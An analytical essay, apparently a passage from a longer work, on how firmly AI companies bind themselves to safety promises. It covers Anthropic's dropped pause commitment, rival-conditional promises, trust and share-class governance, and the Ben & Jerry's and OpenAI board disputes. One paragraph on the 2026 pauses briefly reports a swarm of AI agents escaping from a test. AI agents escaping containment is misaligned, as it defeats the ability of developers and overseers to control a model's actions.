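Mowshowitz also reports a concern from Chris Painter of METR that, without a threshold to act as a tripwire, danger might increase so gradually that no one ever sounds the alarm. Regular risk reports could partly replace the tripwire, but only if readers notice the small change in each report and add the changes up.

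Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw less of a loss than other critics did. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, but said the result would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and whether other companies used it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

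Their case for honesty is convincing, but their comparison is less so because Anthropic could have added the risk reports and kept the promise. Karnofsky says this would not have worked well because the old thresholds would have distorted the reports, but he accepts that the conflict was weaker with the reports than with the roadmap. Under version 3.0, Anthropic probably tells the public more about the risks and has less reason to stop when they are high.

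### Was the old promise misrepresented?

Someone can prefer the new policy and still think Anthropic misled people about the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the AI safety community, takes roughly this view. In exchanges that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise.

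Anthropic presented the promise as firm. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government's work on the subject, it said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. That is hard to reconcile with the later argument that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

Some employees were equally firm. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Most of those conversations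 were private, so outsiders can't check them, but Hubinger's comments were public.

Hubinger has since said he was claiming only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. The text partly supports him. In version 1.0, Anthropic described a process for changing the policy and warned that it would probably amend its testing rules. But it also said it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests, so few readers would have guessed that one of them would remove the duty to pause.

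Karnofsky has a better defence than Anthropic does. He joined the company after it made the promise, and had earlier written that such commitments could include escape clauses. Even Habryka considers him consistent. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, accepts that the company's text and many of its staff made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions that spring that still contained the promise to pause.

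Thomas says there was no single moment when the company decided its commitments were conditional. That may well be true, but someone deciding whether to work there in 2025 would have wanted to know about the discussion. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few concrete examples of people who made important plans because of the promise.

The evidence supports the charge that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to the new policy, also say the company failed to correct that impression. The evidence doesn't show that its leaders planned all along to drop the promise. They could have meant it in 2023 and found it too burdensome to keep by 2026, which is the ordinary form of time inconsistency.

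Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it was "committed" to doing as well as competitors who were transparently careful. Mowshowitz objects to the word "committed" and thinks Anthropic should now call such statements intentions, though he gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. The episode may have reduced trust in Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to have put off investors when the company's shares began trading nine months later.

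### Promises with a rival in the condition

A promise that depends on competitors isn't necessarily weak. In the earlier example of two companies that both do best if both pause, each could safely promise to pause if the other did, but only if each could see what the other was doing.

Anthropic makes three promises of this kind in an appendix to its policy, and OpenAI has made two. The table lists Anthropic's promises as of July 2026.

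| Promise | Condition | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delays development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, and delays if necessary |
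| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building advanced AI first | Stops competing with the project and helps it |

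In every case, the company that made the promise decides whether the condition holds.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgement. Both of its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so if the evidence is poor, it has no duty to delay. The second promise also becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If each of three competitors has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all three are careful is about 51%.

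Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, two careful and one reckless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. Yet this is the sort of race in which people would most want a company to slow down. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises don't cover.

Karnofsky describes these promises as signals of intention and doesn't claim that they solve the coordination problem. He opposes a stricter rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors, because the rule might force a very expensive pause that nobody thought wise. His worry is reasonable because a competitor may use its best model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

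Outside evaluators could help. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and may be better placed than either company to compare them. Its confidentiality obligations would presumably stop it from sharing most of what it sees, but the companies could let it answer one narrow question, such as whether the other company has a model above a certain threshold. Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for this.

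A provision in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does the opposite of Anthropic's promises to delay, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor is careless. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has changed the level of risk. It must also conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

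Outsiders could check whether OpenAI made the announcement, which makes this rule easier to verify than most of Anthropic's. Comparing two companies' safeguards would be much harder. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor also offers limited reassurance, because a very careless competitor would be easy to beat. Mowshowitz similarly argues that it would not be reassuring for Anthropic to be as responsible as the least responsible major competitor.

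The clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the most radical of the five. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

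This would avoid the main problem with pausing alone, because OpenAI would be giving up its place to a careful developer and helping it stay ahead of the careless ones. But the promise relies on OpenAI to judge a competitor generously when it has the most to lose by doing so. OpenAI could say that the competitor had a 45% chance of success instead of 55%, that its safety work was inadequate, or that its values were different, and nobody could prove any of these judgements wrong.

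OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Even if OpenAI accepted that the condition was met, an outsider could not say how much help it owed or when it had to stop selling its own models. A firmer commitment would name someone else to judge the condition and specify what the company must do while the evidence is unclear.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. The pause shows how a company behaves when it has a rule about pausing but also a good deal of discretion. On a strict reading, the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development required a broader pause. OpenAI chose the scope itself and decided when to resume, since no rule specified two weeks or singled out one kind of training.

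Anthropic's policy would not have required even that much. Its promises to delay apply only to models it considers "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and earlier versions only kept that danger under assessment. Any pause Anthropic made that summer because of how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests was therefore voluntary.

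This gives Karnofsky some support. OpenAI could respond to a swarm of agents escaping from a test even though nobody had written a rule for it. A company with good judgement can also pause for dangers that its policy doesn't mention.

However, a two-week pause is a small sacrifice. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something significant by doing so. OpenAI's pause would not meet that standard, even if it counted as evidence about Anthropic. OpenAI also released Astra less than a month after first concluding that it might be Critical.

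A discretionary pause also does little to persuade a competitor to pause. In the earlier game, pausing was the better choice only if a company was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would pause too, and it has to form that belief in advance. If Anthropic learned in late August that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks, it still would not know whether OpenAI would stop the next time.

By November, Anthropic seemed closer to having to apply its own conditional promises. If the company came to agree with METR's Ajeya Cotra that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, it would have to decide whether one of its promises to delay applied. Because Astra was already on sale, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Without it, the company would have to delay only if it found strong evidence that every close competitor could argue convincingly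 that its models were safe, and that Anthropic's own safeguards were worse.

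## How firmly can a company bind itself, and who can release it?

Anthropic's board can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in it lasts only as long as the directors want to keep it. To bind itself more firmly, a company has to give someone else a say over changes. This is called entrenchment, because it makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Someone can nearly always undo even an entrenched rule, so its value depends on who can undo it and what they would gain.

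### Locks on the certificate of incorporation

An ordinary amendment to a certificate of incorporation needs approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares. A company can raise the stockholder threshold to a supermajority, such as two-thirds. Under Delaware law, stockholders then need at least the same supermajority to remove that requirement.

Unvoted shares count against the change. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, meeting a two-thirds requirement takes about 83% of the votes cast. With an 85% requirement, the change fails even if every voter supports it.

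A supermajority requirement lets anyone with enough shares block a change, whatever their motives. If the only people who could block it are investors who would profit from it, the requirement does little for safety.

A company can instead create a separate class of stock and give it to a mission guardian, a body empowered to protect the company's purpose. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by an investment firm, explains that a Delaware company can't amend away the rights of a class of stock unless that class votes to approve. A guardian with the only share in its class can therefore protect its own powers, even if the share is worth nothing. Variant suggests giving such a class a veto over specific actions, such as selling the company or releasing a model that crosses a defined risk threshold. Anthropic's Trust has no such veto over model releases.

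Supermajority rules need careful drafting. In 2024 a Delaware court let the advertising company The Trade Desk move its incorporation to Nevada on a simple majority vote, because the company's two-thirds rule didn't explicitly cover a move out of the state.

Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) lock in their purpose. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on US markets, which found that only four required a heightened vote to weaken their stated mission. Of the other 15, 13 required such a vote to change other parts of their charters, so they evidently knew how to include that protection.

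### Who can make a PBC pursue its purpose?

A company can disregard its stated purpose without amending it if nobody can enforce it. Even stockholders with enough shares to sue over the duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation's directors to balance the public benefit with other interests would find it hard to win. According to Variant, a court would ask whether the directors considered the public benefit, not whether they gave it enough weight. If the directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith.

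A stockholder who won could get a court order making the company change course, but no damages. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion, spread evenly over two years, by neglecting its purpose, and a court stops it after one. The company keeps $1 billion. In the earlier test, L would then consist mainly of legal costs and bad publicity, which may be much smaller than G.

Variant claims that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first public benefit corporation (PBC) statute. This is probably right for listed companies, since only four publicly traded Delaware PBCs had faced stockholder suits, none of them about the duty to balance. The evidence is thinner for private companies, where a small case could go largely unnoticed.

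Hardly anyone has asked courts to enforce the duty, so the lack of judgments doesn't mean they have rejected it. Variant treats Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI as the one attempt, but that suit was a poor test because Musk filed it in 2024, before OpenAI's business became a PBC, and a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

Vague purposes add to the difficulty. The software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and the egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. Anthropic's promise of "responsible" development is more serious but not much easier to measure. Variant suggests that an AI company could instead promise to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

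A court could enforce a requirement in a company's certificate of incorporation that a model pass a named evaluation before release, but the evaluation might soon be outdated, and replacing it would take a stockholder vote. Anthropic had already found it impractical to ask its board to approve each change to its tests. A certificate is better suited to naming who must approve a release than to listing the tests a model must pass.

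A company can also give up PBC status. According to Variant, Musk's xAI incorporated as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, without publishing the progress reports the status required. Stockholders could drop the status by the same vote that elects the board. A simple majority is enough in Delaware too, which is little obstacle if the people who want the change already hold most of the votes.

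### Anthropic's special share

Anthropic explained in 2023 that public benefit corporation status did not make its directors accountable to the public. It therefore created Class T stock, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove some directors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the Trust's design as Anthropic's outside counsel, and they describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of managing property for particular beneficiaries. That purpose mirrors Anthropic's own and includes pursuing profit as well as the public benefit. The design calls for five voting trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and the serving trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

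Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can't forbid such a deal themselves, but they could try to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors if they had enough time.

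The Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in late 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the company's 2026 filing. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it.

Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the purpose the trustees must follow, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Stockholders have a clear reason to sue trustees who neglect profit but much less reason to sue trustees who are too lenient about safety, and the design gives the public no right to do so.

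### How many directors has the Trust elected?

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. The Trust was to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and in any case a majority within four years. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four.

The Trust seems to have elected four people. In Anthropic (2026), the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, credits it with appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. According to loops, it also elected Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, so loops inferred this by elimination.

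Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). If the board split evenly, the certificate let the chief executive break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others during those months, although the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

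There is no public sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees could have solved the problem by filling the seat. But their right to appoint a majority gives less protection when they are slow to use it.

The trustees have changed too. After January 2026, only Shah remained of the original five, who had included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members are well qualified to notice that a board is failing to supervise management, but they might need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

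### Three ways to change the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three routes for amending the Trust's main terms:

1. The trustees and the company's stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trustees can elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders approves the change, without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, once the trustees choose most of the directors, requiring the directors' agreement would be a much weaker check on the trustees.

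The third route matters most to anyone relying on the Trust. Secondary accounts of the certificate put the highest threshold at 85% of total voting power or a combination of votes by separate classes of stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 reading of the text for AI Lab Watch, reports that changing the articles on Class T stock or on amendments also required the approval of at least 75% of the board.

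The accounts disagree about when the highest threshold took effect. One clause, quoted in the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, refers to the date on which the board determines that Anthropic has achieved $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised". TheWrap put Anthropic's fundraising at $7 billion by late 2023, but the clause depends on a defined term and a board decision, so an outsider can't tell from news reports alone when the threshold took effect.

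In a hypothetical company with 1,000 shares, founders own 200, employees 150, financial investors 400 and strategic partners 250. How an 85% threshold works there depends heavily on whether the partners' shares carry votes.

| Who supports removing the Trust | Share of votes if partners can vote | Share of votes if partners can't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and partners | 65% | 53% |
| Founders, investors and partners | 85% | 80% |
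| Founders, employees and investors | 75% | 100% |
| Founders, employees and partners | 60% | 47% |

If the partners can vote, everyone else can remove the Trust over the employees' objections. If the partners can't vote, founders, employees and investors each hold more than 15% of the votes, so any one of these groups can block its removal.

The board requirement would be a further obstacle, because 75% of a seven-member board means six directors. Even if all three directors elected by other stockholders wanted to remove the Trust, they would need three of the Trust's four directors to join them. If only six directors were serving and the rule counted only them, five votes would be enough, including two from the Trust's directors. The trustees could also replace a director who seemed likely to vote against them, if they learned of the plan in time.

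These obstacles protect the certificate, but the override may be in a different document. A writer known as loops read the version Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found nothing that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. So loops concluded that the override must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

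That would fit with the protection Delaware law gives to a separate class of stock. The Trust Agreement could, for example, oblige the trustees to vote for an amendment once enough stockholders had approved it. The Trust would then formally consent to losing its powers, even if the trustees objected.

### A failsafe or a loophole?

Morley and colleagues defend the override as a failsafe against the trustees. Anthropic was trying something new, and trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue strange goals. Without an override, stockholders would have no way to replace them. The required supermajority was also supposed to grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

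Investors had reason to want this protection. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in late 2023 and lost the struggle that followed, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic about the Trust's design, told TheWrap that the company could face the same situation.

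Stein-Perlman argued that the override might leave the Trust powerless. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority the override required, and a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold much of the stock. Even without being used, the override might influence trustees, who might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked for fear of losing their power. He accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, but objected that outsiders could not judge the arrangement while its terms were secret.

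Later disclosures clarified part of this. The certificate set high thresholds. Anthropic has said that Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock and could not trigger the override. The Trust also gained the right to elect a majority of the board, though some critics had doubted that this right would mean much in practice.

The point about secrecy held up better. In October 2026, loops noted that the certificate also referred to an unpublished Voting Agreement, which might restrict how the Trust appoints directors. A high threshold in the certificate gives little protection if another agreement lets stockholders avoid it.

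By mid-2026, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion with the Trust in place. Variant argues that investors are usually paying for the control that such a structure withholds. Anthropic's investors either found the company attractive enough to give up that control, or didn't expect to lose much because of the Trust.

### How the public offering rearranged power

Anthropic described a new structure in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. It has five classes of common stock:

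| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

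There is only one Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts when Anthropic issues more stock, so selling new shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' control. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides. Four people can therefore settle an ordinary stockholder vote even if every other holder of Class A stock opposes them. If the founders can't form a majority, the share generally follows the pattern of the Class A votes.

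An ordinary amendment to Anthropic's certificate now needs both the approval of the board, most of whose members the Trust elects, and a majority of the votes, which the founders control. If dropping PBC status counts as a general matter, outside investors could not force Anthropic to drop it, nor could they block the change if the founders and the board agreed.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' stock would break ties on some issues.

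This is better than leaving the override to outside investors, because employees see more of what happens inside the company, and those who have pledged shares to charity have shown some concern for things other than their own wealth. If they refused to support the founders, the override would fail.

But the Trust is supposed to check management, and the founders are much of the management. Suppose the trustees wanted to replace directors who had approved a reckless release. The founders would probably have supported that release, and they could ask employees whose careers depend on them to help overrule the trustees. A charity pledge doesn't entirely remove the financial motive either, because a higher share price means more money for the charity. Like the bet of Schelling's house buyer, the commitment is weak if the people who can waive it are easily persuaded, and a company's own staff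 are friendlier to its leaders than most people are.

The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days generally begins. After that, Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing and the Class E stock expires, while the Trust keeps its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks Anthropic expects the most important developments in AI to arrive well before that.

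Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its Class T stock. The final prospectus sets out separate amendment terms for that stock. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, if someone who isn't bound by the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. This protection is modest because hardly anyone can enforce that duty.

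The Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has also made it easier to seat a manager on one of the board's main committees. Because of that power, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee.

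### Owners who can't be overruled

Some companies have bound themselves more tightly. A foundation holds about 28% of the equity in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but roughly 77% of the votes, and its charter forbids it to sell the controlling shares. Other stockholders don't have the votes to remove the foundation. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia put all its voting stock in a purpose trust and gave the nonvoting stock to a nonprofit that funds climate work.

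The danger is that the controlling body itself may act badly. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey moved to sell the company, and no stockholder vote could block it. Pennsylvania's attorney general was able to sue to stop the sale because the state supervises charities.

Variant cites research finding that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable investor-owned ones, take less risk and survive longer. This suggests strict entrenchment need not ruin a business. But founders are more likely to give a company to a foundation if the company is already stable and successful, which could explain some of the difference. Patagonia had never taken outside money, while a frontier AI developer needs to raise billions of dollars.

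### Promises by contract

A company can also bind itself by contract, but the other party can then release it from the commitment. For example, Anthropic could promise customers in a contract that it won't release a model before a certain test. Most customers would gain little from a delay, and many would give up the promise in exchange for a discount or early access.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the other side a better reason to insist on the commitment. An AI company would promise to donate a significant part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. The promise costs little to make while such profits seem unlikely.

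Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year, and a company has promised to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output ($1 trillion). If its profit were $1.5 trillion, it would owe 20% of the extra $500 billion, or $100 billion. Courts are used to enforcing debts, and a judge could calculate this one fairly easily from audited accounts, without having to decide whether the company had been "responsible".

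This makes the promise stronger than the house buyer's bet, which the third party would cancel for a modest sum. A charity owed $100 billion would want nearly that much to give up its claim.

A charity that has been promised $100 billion if some future condition is met might accept far less to release the company before then. If everyone thinks there is only a 1% chance that the company will ever owe the money, the claim is worth about $1 billion on average, before any discount for the wait. A charity with urgent needs could reasonably sell the claim back for $500 million. The company would then have escaped its promise cheaply and lawfully, before the public had any reason to pay attention.

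If the contract promised the money to many independent charities, each with the right to sue for its own share, buying them all out would be slower and more conspicuous. The contract would also have to cover subsidiaries and successors, or the company could avoid the promise by moving its profitable business to one of them.

If AI companies made the promise only to one another, they could agree to cancel it. Each might want its rivals to pay, but if several became rich at the same time, they could all gain by releasing one another from the promise.

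## What happened when independent directors used their powers?

There is no public record of a conflict between Anthropic's Trust and the company's management, so nobody knows how well the Trust's powers would hold up in one. Two other groups responsible for protecting a company's mission have been in such conflicts. In 2021 the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to end its sales in Israeli-occupied territory, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. In 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Both groups lost, even though they chose their own successors and investors had no right to remove them.

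### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on political causes for years before Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Unilever's chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, said that "perpetuity" set the deal apart and that Unilever could not "run out the clock". Both quotations come from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the charity and the directors filed together.

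The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, set out how the agreements divided power:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission and integrity of the brand | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Licensing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity |
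| Donations | The board |
| Choice of independent directors | The other independent directors |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members in good faith |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever and the chief executive |

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and independent directors held the other nine. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

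These were unusual powers for the board of a wholly owned subsidiary. But all the staff, including those who ran the website, ultimately answered to a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

For two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and resisted attempts to use cheaper ingredients. They sometimes considered suing Unilever, but didn't.

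### The Israeli licence

Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. A year later, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The directors did not even control the announcement. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not approved this promise, and said so in its own statement to NBC. The promise would also have been hard to keep, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live.

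More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, but the boycott can't explain the whole drop because the company had published disappointing results at about the same time.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the territories, for as long as he liked. The merger agreement let the directors block the chief executive's use of the trademark, but Unilever made this deal itself. Zinger now owned the business he had previously run under licence, so the directors had made permanent the sales they objected to.

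The directors sued the next month. Unilever settled in December 2022 and promised to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later added $2 million a year for ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Zinger kept the rights Unilever had given it.

It is debatable whether the directors acted within their powers. Fried and Reiter think they did not, because the historical mission that the agreement protected was about matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the articles they quote also mention eliminating injustices in "international communities", which a director could reasonably have read as covering the West Bank. The text was too vague to settle the dispute, and many of the purposes that AI companies have adopted are similarly vague.

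Unilever's control over operations mattered more than the wording. In a separate suit by Unilever's shareholders, Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that the company did not have to disclose the 2020 resolution by Ben & Jerry's board. She reasoned that Unilever had kept operational control over whether a boycott took place, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

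### How the owner replaced the board

In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza and breaking its promises about donations. An arbitrator had already ruled on part of the dispute, finding that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund two groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

The directors later added a claim about the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. They allege that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, who became head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever to "fix your board" and threatened to fire him or get rid of the directors if they didn't change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever and, by the directors' account, gave them four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's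 lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

The directors had a right to be consulted but no veto, so Unilever could have replaced Stever over their objections. Anthropic's Trust likewise has a right to be consulted on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy but can't veto them.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the directors' brief, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days, Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)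 reported that six of the board's eight members had gone by late January. The two who stayed had links to Magnum or Unilever.

The merger agreement said the owner could remove directors if a majority of the independent directors asked, but "shall not otherwise remove" anyone from the board. Magnum responded that the directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). This is a clear example of escaping a promise by reinterpreting it. A ban on removal gives directors little protection if the owner can write new eligibility rules and apply them to the sitting board.

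On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He accepted that the merger agreement gave the directors authority over certain matters, but wrote that their powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments.

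Ben & Jerry's itself could in theory sue its owner, but its owner controls it. The directors had warned in their brief that their rights would be "illusory" if they depended on Unilever policing itself. Whatever the correct reading of the contract, anyone designing a body like Anthropic's Trust should give it the right to sue in its own name and the money to do so.

The directors may still win on eligibility, and Mittal is separately suing both companies for defamation. But Ben & Jerry's has operated without its old independent directors since January, so even a complete victory would come late.

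### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had much more legal power. Since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's commercial company. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive and didn't have to protect profits. The company warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion anyway and held 49% of the commercial company.

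In November 2023, four of the board's six members voted out the other two, Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, though Brockman was supposed to keep his job at the company. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, of RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

| November 2023 | The board | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
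| 17th | Dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | Brockman resigns; Microsoft, which had only minutes' notice, says it remains committed to OpenAI |
| 18th | Negotiates with Altman and senior managers | Microsoft and other investors press for his return |
| 19th | Replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider | Microsoft says it will hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues |
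| 20th | Still has Shear in charge | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to move to Microsoft unless Altman returns and the board resigns |
| 22nd | Reinstates Altman; every director except D'Angelo agrees to leave | Two new directors join D'Angelo |

Microsoft soon gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

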